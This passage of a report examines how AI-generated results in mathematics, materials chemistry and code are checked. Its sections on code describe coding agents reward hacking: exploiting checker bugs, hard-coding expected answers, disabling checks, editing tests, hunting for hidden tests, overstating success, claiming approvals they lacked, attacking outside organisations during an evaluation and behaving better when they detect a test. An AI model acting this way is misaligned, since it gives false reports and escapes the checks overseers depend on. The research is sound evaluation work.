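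Exact arithmetic is slow, which matters when a search scores millions of candidates. For one problem, the team compared a fast checker that used rounded numbers with a slower, more reliable one that used fractions. A search can use the fast checker throughout and run the exact one only on the best candidate. This keeps exploits out of the published results, although the search may still spend time on them. Another option is interval arithmetic, which replaces each rounded number with a lower and an upper limit guaranteed to enclose the true value. Two circles cannot overlap if the lower limit on the distance between their centres is larger than the upper limit on the sum of their radii.

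The team used a conservative check for a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can get round the corners of a corridor. Their checker divided the object into small cells and counted only those it could show stayed inside the corridor throughout, so any error could only understate the sofa's volume. AlphaEvolve's sofa has a volume of at least 1.81 by this count. The team estimates the true figure at 1.84 and puts the two best earlier designs at about 1.74 and 1.77.

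Some results have not had such a check. For spherical designs, which are arrangements of points on a sphere, Georgiev and colleagues accepted any candidate whose error was below 0.00000001. Some of these improved on the published records, but the team describes them as high-precision candidates and leaves certifying that an exact solution lies nearby to future work.

### How much the results matter

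Davis accepted that AlphaEvolve's results were valid but doubted their importance. Writing in June 2025, five months before the paper on 67 problems appeared, he concentrated on the two most publicised results. He thought the method with 48 multiplications had little practical value, because multiplying two complex numbers takes three multiplications of real numbers. For matrices of real numbers, the count would be between 50 and 144, which is worse than Strassen's 49. Dumas and his co-authors have since removed this objection with their version. Davis also pointed out that using the method repeatedly on large n × n matrices takes a number of steps that grows as n^2.792, while the best methods known in theory, though impractical, grow as n^2.37.

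On the kissing problem, Davis calculated that the extra ball closed 0.36% of the gap between the old record of 592 and the upper limit of 868. He contrasted this result with a paper by Mikhail Ganzhinov, a 26-page study of symmetry in which 592 takes up one paragraph. He thought such a study was more likely to lead to further mathematics than an arrangement found by search. Davis, who says he is not a mathematician, wanted to hear from specialists before reaching a firm view.

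He also complained that DeepMind had published the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve set records but not the more than 37 on which it did not. Without the failures, or any account of the effort involved, nobody could judge how well the system worked. The paper on 67 problems largely answers this complaint by describing failures as well as successes. It also reports that beating the published record on one easy problem cost as little as a few dollars in language-model fees.

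The defence rests more on speed and breadth than on the depth of any one result. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a co-author of the paper, told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any single result in a few months, but that he and his colleagues, who were not experts in many of the fields, got comparable results in a day or two. Tao described current AI models as good at finding "low-hanging fruit" in long lists of problems, and warned that their successes are scattered among many unreported failures. The paper concludes that AlphaEvolve does well on constructions already within reach of current mathematics and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. This is close to Davis's view of the individual results. The remaining disagreement is over the value of producing many modest results with little effort.

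Some constructions have led to more general mathematics. In a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a pattern that worked for many prime numbers. A second AI system, Deep Think, proved a formula for the pattern's size, and a third translated the proof into Lean. In four and five dimensions the proofs were too hard for the third system, so mathematicians on the team checked them by hand. In a related problem, AlphaEvolve's construction was too complicated to analyse, but it inspired a member of the team to work out a simpler and better one by hand.

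In *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026), Google DeepMind reports that the system has since helped solve some of Erdős's problems and improved bounds for Ramsey numbers and the travelling salesman problem, but gives no figures for these bounds. In the same announcement, Tao says he values the tool partly because it can quickly test whether a proposed inequality has a counterexample, which helps mathematicians decide what to try to prove. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* cites a result from another system, Claude Opus 4.6, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth used to obtain a general formula for splitting a certain network into loops that each visit every point once.

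The best evidence that AlphaEvolve is useful to mathematicians may be a result that nobody had asked it for. In October 2025 a group that included Jordan Ellenberg and Geordie Williamson was looking for pairs of permutations, or orderings of n objects, with the largest possible d-invariant, which roughly measures the complexity of the structure formed by the permutations that lie between the two. AlphaEvolve ran overnight and produced a program of about 50 lines, which Ellenberg noticed reduces to about five when n is a power of 2. The group studied the pairs it generated and found that the permutations between the two form an enormous hypercube, a cube in many dimensions. They published the result in January 2026. Williamson told Quanta Magazine that the structure had been in front of mathematicians for 50 years without anyone noticing it. The score rewarded only a large d-invariant, so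 mathematicians had to recognise the hypercube and its importance themselves.

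## Results that experts must judge, from new materials to written proofs, 2023 to 2026

Anyone with a computer can recheck AlphaEvolve's 593 points exactly, but no such check exists for whether a powder is a new compound or whether a proof written in ordinary English is correct. For these questions, researchers have used software for a first check and left the final judgment to experts. The best-documented examples are a robot laboratory for materials and a language-model agent for mathematics.

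### How the A-Lab made and identified its powders

The A-Lab, in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic compounds by mixing powders and heating them. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe how they chose its targets from the Materials Project, a database of compounds with properties calculated by computer. They took entries that were missing from the main catalogue of known crystal structures and that the calculations predicted to be stable or nearly so. They then removed compounds with toxic, radioactive or very rare elements, and any composition they found in a standard handbook or in recipes extracted from more than 24,000 publications. This left 432 candidates, of which 146 were expected to survive in air. The final list had 58 compounds with readily available ingredients.

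For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients, by analogy with similar compounds, and a second model proposed a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and placed it in an X-ray diffractometer. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, which depend on how its atoms are arranged, so the pattern of peaks the instrument records helps identify the compound.

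The checker was the software that analyzed these patterns. For each target, the team trained a neural network on simulated patterns of known compounds with the same elements, plus the pattern predicted for the target. A second program then adjusted a model of the mixture until the model's calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible. This procedure, called Rietveld refinement, also estimates how much of each compound the powder contains. The A-Lab kept trying new recipes until the target made up more than half of the powder or the recipes ran out. When the automatic fit was poor, people took over the analysis.

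The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), published in *Nature* that November, claimed that the lab had made 41 new compounds. The team made two more by regrinding and reheating samples by hand.

### The dispute over whether any compound was new

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), chemists at Princeton and University College London, reviewed all 43 compounds in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none had been new when the A-Lab paper appeared. They argued that the A-Lab had misidentified most of them and that other chemists had already reported the rest.

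Most of the problems came from disorder in crystals. A crystal is a repeating grid of sites. In an ordered compound, each element has its own sites, while in a disordered compound, two elements share the same sites at random, as sodium and potassium do in a blend of their chloride salts. The calculations behind the Materials Project cannot represent shared sites, so the database lists only ordered structures. Many of the A-Lab's targets were ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in disordered form.

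One of the two compounds made with human help, Mg₃NiO₄, shows how X-rays can tell the two apart. The prediction put magnesium and nickel on separate sites, which would produce an extra peak near 21 degrees, and the measured pattern had no such peak. It did look like a blend of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which mix in any proportion and which chemists have studied for years. The repeating unit of the crystal is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. A blend with three parts magnesium to one part nickel should therefore have a width of about

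0.75 × 4.214 + 0.25 × 4.172 = 4.2035

The A-Lab's own file gives 4.2031, so the powder was almost certainly the familiar blend.

In other cases X-rays could not settle the question. Five of the compounds contained lead and antimony, and chemists had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. In one of them, tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered versions have nearly identical patterns. Even perfect software could not have confirmed the new, ordered structure from those patterns. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material must show that it fits the evidence better than any known material that might have formed, and that the A-Lab had looked only for confirmation.

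They classified the errors in the 36 compounds that the original paper counted as full successes. The other seven were partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the powder. Of the 36, only one had no errors, and some had more than one.

| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence of order, although a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| Very poor match between the calculated and measured patterns | 18 |
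| Structure used for the fit differed from the one predicted | 8 |
| Compound correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

The most common of these was a specification error. The team had tested whether the predicted structure was missing from the catalogue, but a claim of discovery depends on whether the structure of the powder actually made is missing from it. Leeman and colleagues did not have the raw measurements, so they traced the curves from published plots, and they do not present their own fits as definitive. Their case is strongest where the predicted structure requires a peak that the powder did not show, and weaker on exactly which known compounds a sample contained.

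In January 2026, more than two years after the A-Lab paper appeared, *Nature* published an *Author Correction*. In it, Szymanski and colleagues write that by "new" they had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". After refitting the diffraction patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. They dropped one further compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. The correction also removed "novel" from the title and changed "materials discovery" to "materials synthesis" in the summary. The corrected text acknowledges that other researchers had already reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

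In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues concede the point about novelty. The two sides still differ over what the A-Lab made, partly because they define success differently. Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered version of the target as a success if it has the same composition and basic crystal structure, and the blend of magnesium and nickel oxides meets that standard. They also maintain that none of the 36 confirmed patterns can be fitted satisfactorily without the target, which conflicts with Leeman's finding that half of the fits were very poor. *Nature* sent the new analysis to reviewers, so it carries more weight than the original software's verdicts. If it is right, the A-Lab can make a requested compound about 63% of the time, which would be useful to chemists, though it is not the achievement first announced.

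The same mistake happened with MatterGen, Microsoft's AI model for proposing new materials. Microsoft demonstrated it with a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, which chemists then made in a disordered form. Juelsholt's *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* shows that the compound was already known and was in MatterGen's training data.

### What experts removed from Aletheia's answers

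Aletheia, the Google DeepMind agent behind the study of 700 Erdős questions, has a language model check a written proof before a mathematician does. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a loop in which a generator writes a solution and a checker looks for flaws. A solution that passes becomes the final answer, and one that needs minor fixes goes to a reviser and then back to the checker. The agent can also give up on a problem, which the company says saved its researchers time.

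The table follows the answers through the study. Percentages are shares of the 200 that mathematicians were able to grade.

| Stage | Number left | Share of graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions listed as open | 700 | |
| Answers accepted by Aletheia's checker | 212 | |
| Answers with a clear verdict from mathematicians | 200 | 100% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Answered the question Erdős meant | 13 | 6.5% |
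| Not found in the literature | 5 | 2.5% |

If the 12 ungraded answers were about as good as the others, Aletheia answered about 67 questions correctly and about 145 incorrectly. It therefore gave a wrong answer to 23% of the 633 questions it did not answer correctly, and no answer to the rest. The checker usefully narrowed the search, leaving the experts 212 answers to read instead of 700. But we cannot tell from these counts how many correct solutions it rejected.

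According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, the generator, checker and reviser all run on the same model. This is one likely reason for the wrong answers, because a model that finds an argument sound when writing a proof may well find it sound again when checking it. Researchers also use such checkers to supply rewards in training, where a shared blind spot can do more damage.

The experts removed 195 of the 200 graded answers, 137 of them for mathematical errors. An exact proof checker could have caught those errors. It would have accepted the 50 proofs that answered the wrong question, unless someone had first worked out what Erdős meant and written it down correctly, and it would also have accepted the eight that repeated known results. Those eight took the most effort to remove because finding them required the literature search. Aletheia's own references did not always help.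 Its answer to problem 1105 only summarised two papers, and it invented publication details for one that was unpublished.

A week after releasing their results, Feng and colleagues reclassified problem 935 from a new solution to a rediscovery, which reduced the number of new solutions to five. A companion paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), mentions only four.

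Problem 75 took several rounds of checking. It concerns colouring the points of infinite graphs so that joined points always have different colours. Erdős asked for a graph that needs uncountably many colours even though every large finite piece of it contains many points with no edges between them. Aletheia gave a correct answer that followed directly from a theorem published in 2020. Another of the company's models then proved a stronger version that Erdős had also asked about, but the team had to add an assumption to repair an invalid step.

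The team later found essentially the same argument in a 1982 paper by Erdős and two colleagues. They could not tell from the model's logs whether it had rediscovered the proof or copied it. The question became moot when outside experts pointed out that the problem in the database was not the one Erdős had intended. The database had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper, but Erdős had misstated the problem there. The stronger version left out a limit on the size of the graph. The proofs were valid for the problem as printed, so only people who knew the earlier papers could have spotted the error.

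In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke corrected another faulty statement in the database, a misprint in problem 1041. They also found notable partial progress in the existing literature on ten other problems.

### How reliable expert checking is

These counts depend on the mathematicians' verdicts being right. The First Proof project makes their task easier. Its organisers are mathematicians who set questions from their own research whose proofs nobody had published. They know what each question means, and there should be no published answer to find, so the referees can concentrate on whether a proof is correct.

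The organisers published the first ten questions in February 2026 and gave everyone a week to try them. They did not grade the answers, but other experts did. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, these experts judged about five solutions from an internal OpenAI model correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. This success rate is far higher than on the Erdős problems, but the questions are too few and too different for a close comparison.

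*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a more formal round, which the organisers prepared, tested and graded between March and June. Four AI systems submitted 39 proofs, and two or three mathematicians refereed each proof. The referees did not always agree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used their reports to test automatic checkers, but first discarded one system's proofs because they had so many errors. From the rest, it kept only proofs that every referee considered essentially flawless or that every referee thought needed major revisions. Only three were in the flawless group. This selection gives a dependable standard for testing software but leaves out the proofs that are hardest to judge.

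Experiments in medicine have measured how often reviewers miss errors. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues reported sending 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* papers into which they had inserted nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 in the first paper, and training them made little difference. At that rate a single reviewer misses a given error 71% of the time. Three reviewers whose misses were independent would all overlook it 36% of the time:

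0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.36

The true figure is probably higher, because an error that is hard for one reviewer to see tends to be hard for the others. The papers described clinical trials, so the rate may not apply to proofs, which referees often spend months reading.

Errors in published mathematics can last a long time. In 1991 Vladimir Voevodsky, who later won a Fields Medal, and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about abstract spaces. Carlos Simpson argued in 1998 that it could not be true, but he did not identify the faulty step. Voevodsky kept believing the theorem until 2013. He later cited his experience of such mistakes as a reason to have computers check proofs.

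The A-Lab paper had also passed peer review at *Nature* with a claim of novelty that outside chemists challenged within weeks. The authors took more than two years to correct the claim, which came from a 17-day experiment. The gap between producing results and checking them is also growing in mathematics, where about half of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 were unverified at the time.

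Some researchers use both expert review and automatic checking. Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo wrote a paper with key steps from a Gemini Deep Think agent, and according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), they later provided a version in Lean. The proof's correctness then no longer depends on how carefully a referee reads it, although people still have to decide whether the theorem is new and worth having.

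### The dispute over understanding as the goal

Some mathematicians object to treating solved problems as the goal. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They published the declaration on 11 September, a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, as Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*.

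The signatories argue that solving a famous problem used to be reliable evidence of new insight, because such problems normally went unsolved until somebody had a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the idea until it could go into a textbook. Students also learned by working on problems, whether or not they solved them. AI companies now use the same problems as benchmarks, and their systems can produce an answer without any person gaining the understanding that once came with it. The signatories add that companies often rush to announce results before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work.

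This amounts to saying that "has a correct proof" is the wrong specification when the goal is understanding. The signatories do not oppose AI in mathematics and write that it could enhance genuine study.

The strongest reply came from another Fields medallist, Timothy Gowers, who agreed with much of the declaration and that mathematics faces a crisis. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying and failing to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which helped him understand the topic much better when he later studied it. He therefore accepts that people learn from problems they do not solve, but he objects to ranking the goals of understanding mathematics and solving problems. Some mathematicians work on problems to gain understanding, while others mainly want to solve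 problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. Gowers says he has the temperament that the declaration seems to call wrong, and he thinks mathematics has benefited from having both kinds of people. He discloses that OpenAI has given him free and early access to its models but has never paid him.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed (*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). For example, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He writes that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, which he thinks is not necessarily a drawback.

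Neither Gowers nor Nguyen disputes that a solution is now weaker evidence of insight than it used to be. Gowers shows that this matters less to mathematicians who mainly want to know the answer, for whom a correct new proof is an achievement even if it teaches them little. Nguyen's argument depends on mathematicians being willing to interpret the solutions, and the signatories fear that large numbers of rushed results will discourage that work. The hypercube that Ellenberg and Williamson's group found in AlphaEvolve's output is a good example of such interpretation, but the group had chosen the question themselves and had only one short program to study.

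## Code judged by tests and timers, 2025 to 2026

Software seems easier to check than a powder or a written proof, because a computer can run a program, compare its output with the right answer and time it. GenProg had already shown that a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. Since 2025, language models that write and revise code for hours at a time have subjected the same kinds of tests to much more intensive search, and timers have proved flawed too.

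### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

Graphics chips, or GPUs, do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU, for example to multiply two matrices. It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof checker. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. Language models translated operations from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, into CUDA, and an evolutionary search then looked for faster versions. According to Import AI (2025), the company claimed its kernels ran as much as 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's.

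The checker tested both correctness and speed. It ran the new kernel and the original PyTorch code on the same inputs and accepted the kernel if the two outputs agreed to within a small tolerance. It also timed them:

speed-up = time taken by the PyTorch code / time taken by the new kernel

Outsiders soon tested the kernels, and one measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI attributed the false result to a subtle bug in Sakana's code. In a correction published on 22 February and reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana thanked an outside tester known as main_horse and acknowledged that its system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let a number of kernels avoid the correctness check.

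Reused memory can let a kernel pass without computing anything. Suppose the checker runs the PyTorch code first and leaves the right answer in a block of the chip's memory. It then happens to get the same block for the new kernel's output and does not clear it. If the kernel does nothing, the checker reads the old answer and marks it correct. The kernel also appears extremely fast, because doing nothing takes almost no time. This is an implementation bug, not tampering, because the kernel changes nothing in the checker. Clearing the memory before each run would expose such a kernel.

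### The repairs to KernelBench

Sakana was one of several groups working with KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks in which a model has to replace PyTorch code with a faster kernel. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, the maintainers' update to the benchmark, lists the common exploits. These include kernels that do nothing, programs that call an existing library routine instead of containing a new kernel, and programs that contain a new kernel but never run it. Timers also caused errors, because a GPU works through its jobs while the main processor does other work, and a timer that does not wait for the right job to finish stops too early.

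Some of the tasks were poor tests because they were too short. Dozens took only millionths of a second, so the time needed to start a kernel could hide any difference between a good kernel and a bad one. The maintainers enlarged these tasks so that they took between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The time for one simple operation rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

Other tasks had the same answer whatever the input. The softmax function, for example, turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so the average of 100 shares is always 0.01. A program that prints 0.01 would pass without computing a softmax. The evaluation group METR had removed 43 tasks for this and similar faults. The maintainers repaired most faulty tasks instead of dropping them. They kept some of the tasks METR had flagged, because real programs contain the same operations. They also added an option to test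 kernels on more varied random numbers, which makes coverage gaps less likely.

Their most useful addition may be a check that needs no test cases. It compares a kernel's time with the fastest time the chip could physically achieve. Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices takes about 2 × 4096³, or 137 billion, arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion of these a second at the precision in question, so the arithmetic alone needs

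137 billion / 990 trillion per second = 0.138 milliseconds

Moving the matrices in and out of memory takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but this can overlap with the arithmetic. If a kernel appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds, it is therefore not doing the work, or the timer is wrong. Even a time close to the limit is suspicious, because real kernels never use the chip perfectly. The check cannot catch a program that calls somebody else's kernel and takes a plausible time. The maintainers report that after they blocked the known exploits, new ones kept appearing and were often harder to detect. They advise reading any code that scores unusually well.

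### Gains that vanish outside the test

A kernel can also pass a fair test of correctness and speed and still be of no use in a real program. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) at Weco AI measured how often this happens. They reprinted the study in *SpecBench*, a later paper that applies the same idea to larger programs.

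The researchers gave AI agents 43 kernel tasks and 10 tasks in scheduling, packing and similar problems. For 100 steps, an agent proposed changes to the code, saw a score, and built on the highest-scoring versions. On the kernel tasks, the visible score was the speed of the kernel by itself. The researchers then used each kernel in training a complete AI model and measured whether training got faster, but the agents never saw this result. On the other tasks, the visible score covered a limited set of cases and the hidden score covered the full set.

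The table shows how often an agent improved the visible score without improving the hidden one.

| Model | Kernel tasks | Scheduling, packing and similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

More search made the kernel results less trustworthy. The share of tasks with a gain in the visible score exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. The early steps seem to have found most of the real improvements, and later steps increasingly found changes that helped only the visible score.

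Zhao and colleagues call all of these cases reward hacking, which is too broad. Some kernels did exploit the test, for instance by switching off gradient calculation, which training needs but the isolated test did not. But they also count kernels that are really faster if the operation takes up too little of the training time for the gain to show. The figures are good evidence that the visible score was a poor guide to speed in training, but they don't show that four fifths of the kernels were exploits.

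A kernel from AlphaEvolve shows how small a genuine gain can look in real use. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported using the system to find better ways of dividing a large matrix multiplication into blocks, an operation used to train its Gemini models. The search used half of the matrix sizes that came up in practice, and the developers tested the result on the other half. The kernel ran 23% faster on average but shortened Gemini's training by only 1%, which is consistent with the kernel accounting for about 5% of training time. The company measured this gain itself, but it also used the kernel in training, which a kernel that only appeared to run faster would not have shortened. The search also had less room for exploits than Sakana's, because it changed how the chip divided up the work and not what it calculated.

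Zhao and colleagues asked the agents to review their own work for signs of exploitation. When the agents did so after about 15% of steps, the exploitation rate on kernel tasks fell from 78.5% to 61.5%. The rate did not fall when they did so after 10% or 20% of steps. There is no obvious reason why 15% would work better, so some of the improvement may be luck. Reviewing every step that raised the score lowered the rate to 59.1% on kernel tasks but increased it from 44.1% to 64.8% on the other tasks.

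Agents do not necessarily exploit checkers more often as they improve. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search in which agents rewrote the software around their language model and the highest-scoring versions were kept. Later versions exploited KernelBench tasks less often than earlier ones, although the search had not used those tasks to select versions. The experiment does not identify which rewrites caused the decline.

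In SpecBench, agents had to write whole programs, from a reader for a simple data format to an operating system. They could see tests of individual features, but not tests that combined those features. On one task, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had to write a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer. During the search it produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search replaced this version with one that recognised each test program and looked up the answer in a table of 2,900 lines. That version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

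Blatant exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote code for each feature separately, and the features did not work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Adding tests that combine features to the visible set reduced the gap between visible and hidden scores on that task from 35 points to 9, but on the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points. More tests help when the agent can write the right program and lacks only feedback, but they can do harm when the task is too hard for it.

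Another compiler did much better on SpecBench's compiler task, passing 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines of code under human supervision, with more than 900 established test programs to check the work against. Half of the hidden tests came from the collection its developers had already used, so the 83.3% overstates how well it handles unfamiliar tests. But it also passed over 97% of the new tests that combined features in valid programs. It failed mainly by accepting invalid programs when it should have reported an error, and its original tests had included no invalid programs.

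### What a pass on SWE-bench means

SWE-bench Verified, which has been one of the most widely quoted tests of coding agents, uses 500 real bugs from open-source projects. An agent gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and succeeds if its patch passes the project's tests. On 28.5% of a sample of these tasks, patches already known to be wrong passed the tests. An agent can pass such a task with an ordinary mistake in its patch, without changing the tests or looking for a loophole in them.

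The tests also reject some correct solutions. R&D World reports that OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in 2026 after an internal audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined. One of OpenAI's reasons was that a correct solution might fail. The company recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and the next day someone responded on the forum LessWrong with a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*.

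Another problem with SWE-bench Pro is that agents can find the answers. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an analysis by Cursor, a company that makes coding software. Cursor had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, and the reviewer judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution. The reviewer may have misjudged some attempts, but it seems unlikely that retrieval was actually rare. A retrieved patch may work well, just as a rediscovered proof of an Erdős problem is correct, but it isn't evidence that the agent could fix a bug nobody has fixed before.

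Weak tests, leaked answers and tampering can all raise the same score, so nobody can tell them apart from the pass rate alone. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) separated them by searching the records of its past evaluations with an AI model and having people confirm each case. Hamin and Edelman published the results in November 2025. In 0.1% of attempts on SWE-bench Verified, agents succeeded by looking up newer versions of the code. In 0.2%, they passed the tests without fixing the bug. All the cases in the second group came from OpenAI's o4-mini, on 5 of 498 tasks. In one, an internal check failed when it should have passed, and the model disabled the check instead of fixing it.

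Every model that CAISI examined on this benchmark edited test files at least once, and o4-mini did so eight times. The edits had no effect because the scoring system restored the original files before grading. Across its benchmarks, CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successful ones. Restoring the files could not undo o4-mini's disabling of a check, because that check was in the program and not in the tests, but a better test would have caught it.

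CAISI's rates are lower bounds, because its search could miss cases, and they depended heavily on the benchmark. The rate was 4.8% on a set of cybersecurity tasks where the checker tested only whether a server had reached a certain state, such as no longer responding. Some agents crashed the server without using the weakness they were supposed to exploit. According to NIST's *Background*, part of the same publication, CAISI did not try to establish what the models intended, because the score misleads whether or not a model understood that it was breaking the rules.

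### How often agents exploit the check

METR's measurements show how much the rate of exploitation depends on the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 exploited the check in 0.7% of attempts on one large set of tasks. On another set, RE-Bench, it did so in about 30% of attempts, and on one RE-Bench task it eventually did so in every attempt. METR suggests that this may be because the model could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which made flaws easier to find. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder.

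Telling the model not to cheat made little difference. Rogero reproduces METR's results for several wordings of one task. The model exploited the check 80% of the time with the original instructions, and just as often when asked not to cheat. When it was asked to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended, the rate was 95%. Differences of this size may be due to chance, but the rate was at least 70% with every wording.

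*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that exploits were common only when the test was unfair. The benchmark gave agents 154 hard programming problems, along with test files that they could read and edit. On the 145 problems whose tests matched the question, Claude Code wrote the expected answers into its program 2.1% of the time and OpenAI's Codex did so 0.7% of the time. Google's Gemini CLI never did this, but on 0.7% of these problems it altered the test files before running them.

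On the other nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the question. One problem asked for any pair of numbers with a certain property. For the simplest input, any positive whole number followed by 1 was correct, but the test accepted only 20250126 followed by 1. Codex hard-coded the expected answers on four of the nine problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Rejecting valid answers usually only slows a search, but here it left agents with almost no way to pass except by exploiting the test. Nine problems are too few to compare the agents.

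Gabor and colleagues also found that hidden tests added little to what an AI judge could detect by reading the code. Three of Claude Code's programs used shortcuts that did not solve the general problem and still passed every hidden test. EvilGenie's hidden tests were drawn at random from the same collection as its visible tests, so they had the same gaps. SpecBench also relies on hidden tests, but these used the programs in a different way, so the two sets of results do not necessarily conflict.

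Models have changed a lot since these studies, but cheating rates have not consistently fallen. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. METR normally reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of work for a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the exploits.

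| Treatment of attempts that exploited the check | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Counting exploits as failures, the usual practice, may underrate a model that could have solved some of the tasks without them. Excluding exploits removes all the data for several of the longest tasks.

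When the known routes to the answers are blocked, agents still look for others. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) reports tests on new problems in an environment from which the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find them, mostly on the hardest problems. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, then the files that store that history, and then the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the program or the hidden tests. Gui thinks the models learned this in training environments that did leak answers. In the most serious case so far, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other outside organisations during an evaluation in July 2026. METR investigated the incident.

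The newest comparison, from the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, shows large differences between current models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited the scoring or overstepped its limits in 0.8% of tests, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Not all of Gray Swan's 25 scenarios involve tests of code. In one, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using. The figures therefore can't be compared with METR's or CAISI's to measure progress since 2025.

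A low rate may also mean that a model has recognised the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the effect of adding one sentence to tell the model that its environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts with the sentence and 34% without it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 53% and 57%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but they are a reason to doubt that rates from recognisable tests will hold in ordinary work.

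Records of real use are better evidence on that point. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for their own projects. In about 2% of sessions an agent seriously overstated its success, and in about 2% an agent seriously evaded review, for example by claiming an approval it did not have. One agent that was updating a set of tests deleted a test it could not get to work, then reported that the tests had been converted.

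## What checker errors do to a model trained on the verdicts, 2025 to 2026

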